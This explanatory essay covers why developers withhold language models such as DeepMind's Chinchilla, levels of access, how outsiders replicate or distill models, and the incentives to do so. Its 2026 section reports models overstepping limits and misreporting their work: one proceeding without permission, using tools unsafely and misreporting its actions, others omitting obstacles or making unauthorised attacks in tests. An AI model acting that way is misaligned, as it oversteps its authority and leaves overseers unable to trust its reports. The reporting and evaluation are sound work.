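# Chinchilla and other AI models never offered through an API: why they are withheld and how others replicate them

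## Chinchilla and the ways a model can be made available

Chinchilla is a large language model that DeepMind, the London laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, described in a research paper in March 2022. It scored higher than any earlier model on a widely used test of academic knowledge. DeepMind announced in the same paper that it would not release the model. The public has never been able to download Chinchilla or use it through an API, an interface for sending text to a model on the developer's computers and receiving its output. Chinchilla is therefore a withheld model, meaning one that is publicly known but that its developer does not offer to the public in any form. Other developers have withheld models before and since, and some outside groups have responded by building their own. How quickly and cheaply they can do so affects what a developer gains by withholding a model.

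### Language models, parameters and compute

*Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), DeepMind's announcement of Chinchilla's predecessor Gopher, describes language models as "systems that predict and generate text". Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training on an enormous body of text, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Researchers track this with the loss, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit the real text. To generate text, the software picks a likely next token, appends it and repeats.

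A model's parameters, which most people call weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is how many it has. After training, the weights are stored as one very large file that holds everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy, suitable hardware and a modest amount of code can run the model and change it, so deciding whether to release a model is largely deciding who gets a copy of its weights.

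Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that training takes. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs twice as much, which makes four more. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 5.0 × 10²³ operations by this formula. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 5.9 × 10²³. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, counted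 the operations in more detail and treat the two budgets as the same.

### What DeepMind published and what it kept

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to split a fixed training budget between a larger model and more text. They concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should use roughly 3.2 times as many of each. An influential 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data for the same increase. Developers had mostly put their extra compute into size and trained their largest models on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 smaller models to estimate that Gopher's budget would have been best spent on a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters, and they trained Chinchilla to test that estimate at full scale.

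Chinchilla did well on MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25% and human experts about 90%. It averaged 67.5% (67.6% in the paper's results table), compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Competitive forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4%, so Chinchilla passed their figure about fifteen months early. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and did worse in four. Differences in training make the comparison with Gopher slightly inexact, because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the tests of pure text prediction, since a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on the test passages. Chinchilla was also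 much cheaper to run than Gopher because it was a quarter of the size.

Its lead was short. In a DeepMind blog post two weeks after the paper, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, reported that PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google, had outperformed it on a range of tasks with about five times the compute. (The post gives 1.3 trillion training tokens for Chinchilla, against the paper's 1.4 trillion.)

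The release decision appears near the end of the paper in the model card, a standard form that documents a model's purpose, data and risks. The entry under "Primary Intended Users" reads: "DeepMind researchers. We will not make this model available publicly." The card lists research on language models as the main use and warns against building applications on Chinchilla without further work on safety and fairness.

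DeepMind did publish the method, though. The same paper gives the number of layers, the learning rate, the batch size, the mix of text sources and the fitted formula for the loss. The peer-reviewed version, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, won an Outstanding Paper award in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Competitors could act on the central finding at once without access to the model, but nobody outside DeepMind could query Chinchilla or rerun its tests, so they had to trust the scores DeepMind reported.

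### Levels of access

The labels "released" and "not released" are too coarse for most cases. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) proposed a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an app or website, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. She based the scale on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022, and put Gopher at the closed end. Researchers still use her levels; *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) maps its own terms onto them.

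*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives a more recent version of the table, with seven rows. It no longer counts staged release as a level, which seems right, since releasing a model in steps is a schedule and each step has its own level. It separates APIs that only answer queries from those that also let customers fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own examples. It also separates models with published weights, data and code by whether the licence restricts their use.

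Both scales put a model that nobody has heard of in the same class as one with a detailed paper. Solaiman mentions the difference in passing, but it matters a great deal for replication, because outsiders can follow a method only if it is published. The table below therefore splits the closed end of the scale in two. It also gives a row to partner access, which Solaiman treats as a separate choice about who can use the model.

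| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secret model | Nothing, for want of knowing that it exists | None while the secret holds |
| Published paper only | Read the method and results, check the published data, build a similar model | Gopher, Chinchilla |
| Partner access | Use the model if selected, on the developer's terms; otherwise only read about it | GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 |
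| Public app or API | Send inputs and receive outputs; with some APIs, fine-tune | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Open weights | Run, study, modify and copy the model, as far as hardware and licence allow | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Fully open | All of that, and repeat the training from the original data and code | OLMo |

Real cases often don't fit any single row of the table. A developer may acknowledge a model and show some of its work without publishing a method that others could follow. Mills described such models at two companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of her reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, one unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Outsiders can check a proof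 that a company publishes, but it gives competitors very little of the help with replication that the Chinchilla paper did.

A developer can also withhold a single version of a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

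Partner access has become common for models that could help with cyberattacks or other dangerous work. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the US government had approved, with broad access to come later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). In November the company limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). A company can also offer the same underlying model at two levels of access. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog's round-up of vendors' announcements, Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, goes mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme.

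A public API lets more people use a model while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can watch for abuse, cap requests, change the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers as lost for every copy once the weights are out. Writers on AI governance call this kind of controlled use structured access. Customers can still learn more than the developer discloses. Solaiman gives the example of a testing tool built by EleutherAI, an open research collective, which researchers used to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

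When a model's weights are open, people can use it without going through the developer. They can see the probability the model computes for every possible next token, fine-tune it without permission and remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues stress that releasing weights is irreversible, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already made.

Someone who is allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on your own machines takes at least eight top-end graphics processors, which cost $200,000 or more, not including the servers. Renting hardware lowers the upfront cost, but a researcher with a few hundred dollars may still get more done with a closed model through an API than with open weights too large to load.

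Developers release only the weights of most models they call "open source". A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation, which is everything an independent group needs to repeat the work. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classifies OLMo, a model family from the non-profit institute Ai2, as fully open and DeepSeek-R1 as open-weight. The boundary is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a formal definition of open-source AI, accepts "sufficiently detailed data information" in place of the complete training data.

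### Four ways of following a withheld model

People use "replication" loosely for almost any attempt to catch up with someone else's model. The term covers four activities, which require different things from the original developer.

Replication in the strict sense means rebuilding a model by following its published method as closely as possible, as Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen did in 2019 with the largest version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released it. This requires a good description and a great deal of compute. Solaiman notes that nobody can reproduce the same model without its entire original training data, so a replication without that data is an approximation. DeepMind has not released MassiveText, the dataset it used to train both Gopher and Chinchilla.

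Matching means reaching the original's measured performance by any method. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when its R1 model performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, according to Bengio and colleagues. A matching model may differ from the original in size, data and design, and may behave differently outside the tests on which their scores are equal. These differences may not matter to someone who wants only the capability.

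Reanalysis takes far fewer resources than rebuilding a model. Researchers check whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data. In 2024, a group at Epoch AI, a research institute, recovered data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and refitted its formula for the loss. Reanalysis can correct a scaling law, but it cannot verify Chinchilla's reported score of 67.5% on MMLU.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Solaiman and colleagues, DeepSeek used it to make small versions of R1, some of which can run on a personal computer. DeepSeek distilled its own model, but an outsider with access to an API can also collect outputs, whether or not the terms of service allow it. Chinchilla never had an API, so outsiders could not gather its outputs in any quantity, and anyone who wanted an equivalent had to work from the paper.

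## The reasons developers give for withholding models

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the paper that introduced Chinchilla, does not explain why DeepMind would withhold the model. Developers tend to explain a release decision in a sentence or two, if at all, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from risk sections in papers, remarks by staff, interviews with executives and launch announcements. None of these sources is neutral. A chief executive has seen the whole decision but is also promoting the company, and a former employee, who has little reason to flatter the company, may have seen only one team's part in the decision.

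### Misuse and harm

The Chinchilla paper gives no explicit reason for withholding the model, though the risks listed in its model card come closest to one. The training text came from the internet, and Hoffmann and colleagues expected it to contain toxic and biased material and probably personal information. In their tests, Chinchilla could produce toxic language, particularly after a toxic prompt, and it associated dieticians and receptionists with women and carpenters and sheriffs with men. They worried most that people would use it to write false information to spread, or to write racist, sexist or otherwise toxic text with harmful intent. They considered filtering toxic material out of the training data but decided against it because earlier research had found that filters can introduce biases.

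These worries probably contributed to the decision, but the card does not link the two. Developers list similar risks for models they release, and nearly everything on Chinchilla's list also applied to GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling through an API. The risks are also stronger reasons to withhold some kinds of access than others. For example, a model's tendency to repeat stereotypes is a good reason not to build a recruitment tool on it, but a weak reason to keep academics from studying it.

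Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, told an outside researcher that ethical concerns were "the single most important reason" for withholding LaMDA, a conversational language model that Google described in January 2022 but did not release at the time. She admitted that this can sound like public relations, but she thought everyone in her management chain was genuinely worried about generative models falling into the wrong hands. She also said Google was very sceptical of using such models even in its own internal products. This scepticism supports her account, because a company that only wanted to keep a technology from its rivals would have no reason to keep it out of its own products, although worries about quality or embarrassment could also explain it.

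Google explained why it was withholding Imagen, a system that generates images from text descriptions, when it presented the work in May 2022. The researchers cited the risk of misuse and said they would not release the code or a public demo for the time being. They also cited problems with the training data, part of which came from LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web that includes pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They hoped to find a way to let outsiders audit the system without opening it to everyone. This explanation is fuller than the one in Chinchilla's card because it connects the risks to the decision and describes what might change it.

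### Engineering effort and running costs

Official statements rarely mention that releasing a model is a lot of work. In an online discussion of another DeepMind paper, a researcher on the company's safety side wrote that DeepMind generally kept weights and code private because publishing them was "a huge hassle", as its codebase was completely different from those used outside industry. The researcher said that safety staff therefore had little of a decision to weigh in on.

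If that was the normal practice, the sentence in Chinchilla's model card may just record a default. Developers don't need a strong reason to leave a model unreleased, and the people who trained Chinchilla had other work to do. The remark comes from one employee and concerns releases in general, so it can't establish why Chinchilla was withheld. It is still useful evidence because it doesn't make the company look especially responsible or shrewd.

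The effort of releasing a model is a better explanation for not offering a download than for not offering an API. A developer that runs an API can keep using its own codebase, though it has to build a service around the model and support customers. OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs were already running such services by early 2022, and DeepMind had the support of Google's money and engineers.

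Running costs are also a poor explanation for why Chinchilla was withheld, because its small size made it cheaper to run than GPT-3. Developers do cite the cost of serving a model when they withdraw an old one. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex on 23 December 2026. The company said that retiring old models "frees up compute so more people can use our more capable models", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). That reason applies to a model that already has a replacement. The same shortage of hardware could keep a new model from the public, but none of the developers discussed here has given that as a reason for withholding one.

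### Commercial advantage

Companies seldom say openly that they are withholding something to stay ahead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, came close in an interview published by Time in January 2023. He complained about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read published AI research without contributing any. He suggested that the industry might soon have to stop publishing its findings openly.

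Hassabis also said that DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing the Chinchilla paper would be unethical, since less scrupulous firms might use its findings to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published it partly because, in his words, "we weren't the only people to know".

This is hard to reconcile with the model card, which lists mostly toxic text and false information as dangers. DeepMind withheld the model but published the method, which competitors could use. This may partly be because a company benefits more from publishing a method than from publishing weights. A detailed paper makes the results believable and helps attract researchers, who want people elsewhere to see and build on their work. Releasing the weights adds little to this and may save a competitor the cost of training. NVIDIA, which makes the processors that most AI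 developers use, similarly published the training code for its Megatron language model but kept the trained weights. Toby Shevlane, who studied such decisions, noted in 2022 that the code served NVIDIA's commercial interest because it encouraged people to train models on NVIDIA hardware.

DeepMind later became more careful with papers as well. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that the company had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The staff linked the changes to competition. A person close to DeepMind responded that it still published hundreds of papers a year. By then DeepMind was responsible for Gemini, Google's main commercial model, so the company had more to gain from keeping a useful finding secret than it had in 2022. For anyone hoping to replicate a model, such rules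 could matter more than whether the weights are released, because a finding like Chinchilla's might now reach outsiders half a year late or without the details that made it easy to use.

### Models that became available later

DeepMind built a possible product on Chinchilla, a dialogue system called Sparrow, which it presented in September 2022. Sparrow learned from human ratings to give useful answers, follow a set of rules and support factual claims with evidence from the web. Hassabis told Time that the company was considering a "private beta" in 2023. It was holding Sparrow back to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and he thought it was right to be cautious.

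The Sparrow beta does not appear to have opened, and the model seems to have stayed withheld. It would have been the most likely way for the public to use some version of Chinchilla. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and the chatbot it offered to the public was Bard, later renamed Gemini.

Turc had said only that Google had not released LaMDA "yet". From August 2022, Google let small groups try the model in tightly limited demonstrations, and in March 2023 it opened Bard to the public, at first running on a lighter version of LaMDA.

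PaLM overtook Chinchilla within weeks. Google described it in April 2022 but gave outsiders no access. In March 2023 the company announced a PaLM API, at first for selected developers. The model behind it was smaller than the one in the paper, and Google soon moved the service to a successor called PaLM 2. The original 540-billion-parameter model arguably never became public. Google also withheld Imagen at first, then began offering Imagen models to its cloud customers in 2023. By then, outsiders had built similar systems from the paper.

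Describing any recent model as "never released" is risky, because developers who decline to release a model often mean "not yet". They may eventually release a smaller or later version under the same name.

The timing of Bard's release is also evidence about Google's motives. Bard opened to the public less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Google had been working on safeguards for longer than that, but it is hard to believe that they happened to become good enough just then. The ethical worries that Turc described may well have been sincere, but they seem to have counted for less once waiting meant losing users to a competitor.

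### Withheld and restricted models in 2026

The clearest case of a withheld model in 2026 is GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to OpenAI's most capable model that the company had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI dropped the plan because the model had failed to meet its standards for safety and alignment, which is how far a system acts as people intend. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and did not accurately report what it had or had not done. Some of this behaviour came with an improvement in persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined than earlier models to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that benefit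 against the risk that the model would overstep its instructions.

OpenAI was concerned about what its model might do when a customer gave it an ordinary task, whereas in 2022 Google and DeepMind were mainly concerned about what people might do with a model. A company also has a commercial reason to care about how its model behaves, because few businesses will pay for an assistant that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did.

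OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 and train it further for later GPT-6 versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. GPT-6.1 was still unreleased at the beginning of December, and its successor has a related weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement covered by Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) that in two tests the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company added instructions in Codex that make such omissions less common and said it was still investigating. It presumably considered this a milder fault than the ones that kept it from releasing GPT-6.1. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", but without a number for the bar, outsiders can't tell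 how far short it fell or by how much GPT-6.2 cleared it.

OpenAI's reasons are less clear for the model behind the 722 mathematics manuscripts it published in October 2026. The model was still unreleased in November. Mills reported that staff feared such models were unsafe, but this doesn't establish why the company withheld it. OpenAI may also have wanted to finish testing the model or keep it for a future product.

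Anthropic's Claude Mythos models differ from fully withheld models because some outsiders can use them. The company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and has continued to restrict its successors. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Mythos lacks some of the safeguards against misuse that allow it to offer Fable, the public version of the same model, to everyone. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's safeguards block the writing of software exploits, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers instead.

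The two versions cost the same, so Anthropic is not using the restriction to charge more per query. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers outside the cyber verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through a product called Claude Security. The product scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them, which is a much narrower use than unrestricted access to the model. That is consistent with a worry about misuse, but it also gives large customers something the general public can't buy. On 30 November Anthropic extended access to verified security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

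OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra widely but has reserved its most powerful cyber functions for vetted users. The company first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers would follow within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In the same week it rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, which Mint explains as the ability, with suitable tools and access, to discover new vulnerabilities and work out an attack on a secure system without human help.

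The GPT-6.2 models have the same critical rating, and OpenAI again chose to sell them with stricter safeguards, which by its own account also block some legitimate security research. Infobae reported that in late November, security teams in Daybreak, the company's programme for defenders, were still using earlier versions and OpenAI had given no date for GPT-6.2. OpenAI therefore releases a model with a critical rating if it thinks the safeguards are good enough. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason, the model's conduct on ordinary work. How much such restrictions achieve depends partly on how soon competitors reach the same level.

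A developer can also hold back an ability by not training it into the model. Anthropic limited how much Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 improved at skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, so even customers with access to Mythos don't get the withheld ability. Anthropic says both models perform roughly as well as its Opus 5.5 at these skills.

### How far to trust the stated reasons

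The same decision usually serves both safety and commercial interest, so it is hard to tell from a developer's statement which mattered more. Anthropic, for example, takes measures against distillation and warns that someone who trains a model on Claude's outputs can reproduce its capabilities without its safeguards. This is true, but the copy would also compete with Claude. Anthropic's limits on AI research skills likewise serve both purposes, since they make its model less useful to competitors trying to improve their own.

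Sceptics conclude that companies have several motives for withholding models and cite safety because it sounds the most respectable. Describing a model as too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is, and the company gives up little if it had no product ready. The circumstances of the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement fit this view. It came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and on the day that Anthropic launched a competing model, Asianet Newsable noted. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI gave none of these as a reason. By November it was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg, and a reputation for care is useful to a company seeking investors.

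Some researchers object that, even if developers are sincere, withholding a model prevents outsiders from working on the faults that supposedly justify withholding it. Meta's AI researchers argued in 2022, when they published their large language model OPT, that restricted access was slowing progress on problems such as bias and toxicity. Chinchilla's model card lists both among the main harms. DeepMind could have answered part of this complaint by giving a few outside groups access without publishing the weights.

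The developers' best reply is that restraint costs them money. OpenAI went to its developer conference without the model it had planned to launch the following month, and the faults it admitted are embarrassing for a company that sells AI agents. Rai quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Safeguards can also lose customers, since someone whose legitimate request is blocked may go elsewhere. Anthropic reported about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version in early testing, and said the protection was as robust as before. The sceptics' reading does not explain well why developers would accept such losses. It is more convincing for a research model such as Chinchilla, because DeepMind had no customers waiting for it and gave up very little by withholding it.

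Independent tests would help settle whether a developer's safety reason for withholding a model is sound, though they can't show the developer's motive. Their results don't always agree with those of the developer's own tests. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulated cyberattacks and found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain, meaning the outside software that a target relies on. The tests set different tasks, so both results can be right. But a developer that relied only on its own test would see a clear improvement in the new model and miss a reason to withhold it.

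## How withholding, an API and open release change the incentive to replicate

A developer's motive for withholding a model makes little difference to an outsider who wants one. The outsider cares about what such a model would be worth, what it would cost to build, and how much of that value the original developer already offers. A simple rule combines these. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An actor builds its own model if

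p × (V − A) > C

where p is the chance that the project succeeds, V the value of owning such a model, A the value of the access already on offer, and C the cost of the attempt. Subtracting A makes sense because someone who succeeds no longer needs the original, while someone who fails can go back to using it.

Suppose a company thinks a model would be worth $20 million to it and expects to spend $5 million on a replication attempt with a 50% chance of success. If the original is withheld, the company gets no value from it, so the expected gain from building is 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million. That exceeds the cost, so the company builds. Now suppose the developer opens an API that is worth $12 million to the company after fees. The expected gain from building falls to 0.5 × ($20 million − $12 million), or $4 million, which is less than the cost, so the company does better using the API.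 The company would break even on building if the API were worth $10 million.

A published method raises p, because outsiders know that the approach works, and lowers C, because they can skip many failed experiments. If the same company had a 20% chance of success without the paper, its expected gain would be $4 million and it would not try. By this rule, outsiders have more reason to replicate a model when its developer publishes a detailed paper but withholds the model, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, than when the developer publishes nothing or releases the model openly.

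The incentive to replicate a model also depends on whether outsiders expect to get access to it. An outsider who expects an API within months can wait for it, and building usually gets cheaper in the meantime as hardware and software improve. Developers who say "not yet" therefore give others a reason to wait. DeepMind gave no such reason with Chinchilla, because it flatly refused to release the model.

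### Users, researchers and rivals

The value of access (A) depends on what someone wants a model for. The table shows the expected gain from building, p × (V − A), with V at $20 million and p at 50% for everyone. The assumed share of V that an API supplies is 90% for users who need outputs, 40% for researchers who need weights and 5% for rivals who want control and revenue. For open weights, the assumed shares are 95%, 90% and 40%.

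| Group | Model withheld | Public API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $10m | $1m | $0.5m |
| Researchers | $10m | $6m | $1m |
| Rivals | $10m | $9.5m | $6m |

If a replica costs $5 million to build, users build one only if the developer withholds the model, researchers build one unless they can get the weights, and rivals build one in every case.

Very few users could build a large model, and one person's need for a writing assistant would never justify the expense. But someone else can earn money or a reputation by meeting users' unmet demand. An API therefore discourages replication by satisfying the few users who could have built a model themselves and by leaving fewer customers for anyone who builds one to sell.

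An API is less useful to researchers, who may need to inspect a model's internal calculations and change some of them to learn how it arrives at its answers. Repeating an experiment later requires the same model, and a company can alter or retire a model behind an API at any time. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI wanted an open version of GPT-3 for this kind of work even though OpenAI already offered an API, according to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work.

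A rival gains little from buying API access, since the supplier can raise the price, change the terms or cut it off. Building its own model also trains its staff for the next one. Open weights are more useful because a rival can run them as its own service if the licence allows, but so can everyone else, which pushes down the price. Access by others can thus lower V for a rival as well as raise A. How much this matters depends on whether the rival hopes to sell an equivalent model or mainly wants the experience of making one.

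Partner access divides these groups further. A may be close to V for a company on the partner list, but it is zero for everyone else unless the developer also sells a safer version, as Anthropic does with Fable. The excluded companies may hear from the partners how good the model is.

### How an API can encourage replication

People may not realise what a model is worth until they can try it. Suppose a rival has read the paper, doubts the results and puts V at $8 million. Its expected gain from building is $4 million, less than the $5 million cost, so it doesn't build. After an API opens and the rival sees what customers do with the model, it raises its estimate to $20 million. Access is worth only $1 million to it, so its expected gain from building rises to $9.5 million, which now justifies the cost.

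An API can draw much more attention to a model than a paper alone. Shevlane found that public interest in GPT-3 peaked nearly two months after the paper, when early API users posted their demonstrations. That attention may have brought more customers as well as more imitators, so it doesn't show whether the API raised or lowered the overall incentive to replicate the model.

An API can also lower the cost of building, because outsiders can train on its outputs (distillation) or compare their own models with the original. In the table, a user with API access would gain only $1 million from building, so would not spend $5 million on it. If distillation cut the cost to $500,000, the attempt would be worthwhile. Distillation is a particular problem for developers because it can tempt the customers the API was supposed to satisfy into building their own models.

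On balance, an API could either reduce or increase replication. It should reduce replication most when many people want a model's outputs, already know how good they are and can't cheaply train a copy on them. It is more likely to increase replication when specialists have underestimated the model. Every rival laboratory could read Chinchilla's results in a paper, so an API might have taught them little, though it would have shown the public much more.

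### One release is enough

Open release removes most people's reason to replicate a model, and those with the weights can work on adapting it instead. But the developer can never withdraw the weights once they are released. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer can't make people install a corrected version either, and someone who wants to exploit a flaw will prefer the old one.

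The number of groups able to release an equivalent therefore matters a great deal. If N actors each have an independent chance q of releasing one, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). With twenty developers, it is 88%. If one of the ten withholds the model, the chance that at least one of the other nine releases it is still 61%.

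*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this formula to describe a problem that arises even if everyone means well. In its model, several actors can each take a step that affects everybody. Each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm, but estimates its value with a random error. When the step is harmful, the most optimistic actor may take it anyway, even if the others judge it correctly. In one example, where the errors follow a bell curve and the harm is as large as a typical error, the chance that somebody goes ahead reaches about half with only four actors.

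Assuming independent errors probably overstates the problem for AI developers, because they read the same papers and run similar safety tests. If ten developers always reached the same judgement, the chance of a release would stay at 10%. For real developers, the chance in this example is somewhere between 10% and 65%. The calculation also leaves out self-interest. A company may release a model it considers harmful in order to weaken a competitor, or withhold a harmless one to protect its sales.

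Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, for instance by sharing their information, voting or deferring to an institution. Someone who can't consult the others can still consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and set a higher threshold for acting.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calculates how much this last kind of reasoning helps. Suppose fifteen actors each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a release would do good, and good and harm are equally likely beforehand. If the release would be harmful and everyone follows their own judgement, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 99%. But a careful actor can reason that its decision matters only if the other fourteen hold back, and that their restraint is evidence against release.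 The post calculates that if everyone reasons this way, an actor who favours release should go ahead only about 15% of the time. By the same formulas, the chance of a harmful release would then be about 43%. A majority vote would reduce it to less than 2%, so this reasoning helps much less than coordination would.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, objects to the remedy. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted handwashing in hospitals, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. The essay points out that fear of punishment, loyalty and lack of money already discourage dissent, and that a general rule in favour of conformity would discourage it further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might have done more harm than good. They think the case for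 it is stronger in modern science, which rewards people for being first and may have only a weak bias against acting alone.

AI research in 2019 fit that description fairly well, since researchers expected one another to publish code and models. The largest companies now have strong commercial reasons to withhold their models, so there is less reason to assume they release too much. The curse is still a good reason to expect that if enough groups can build an equivalent model, one of them will release it.

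### The case for controlled access

An API reduces the damage from a mistaken release because the developer can correct the mistake. Shevlane's broader argument in *Structured Access* (2022) starts from the fact that a model's weights are both information people can copy and a tool they can use. Structured access gives customers the tool without the information needed to recreate it.

Publishing only part of the information about a technology is a poor alternative, because someone who knows enough to use it well usually knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but people could find a substitute online and then use all of it.

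Shevlane describes two sets of controls that a developer needs. The first governs who may use the model and for what. A developer can turn away customers who plan to use its language model to diagnose illnesses, without removing medical text from the training data. The second set prevents customers from modifying or reproducing the model, which would let them avoid the first set. Limits on the number of queries, for example, make it harder to train a copy on the model's outputs.

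Structured access therefore depends on replication being difficult. In the thesis, Shevlane calls the GPT-3 API a bottleneck and argues that it would still work if other companies offered similar models through well-guarded APIs. A free download of an equivalent model would do much to undermine it. The researchers and rivals in the table still have reason to build their own models after an API opens. They therefore matter more to the policy than the many users the API satisfies, and their main obstacle is cost.

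Developers could reduce researchers' incentive to replicate a model by offering them more than queries. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher could write a program to analyse the model and send it to the developer, who would run it and return the results. Trusted researchers could get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. These arrangements would raise A for researchers while keeping the weights private, though a researcher studying the developer's failings may not want to ask the developer for permission.

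### When publication helps attackers

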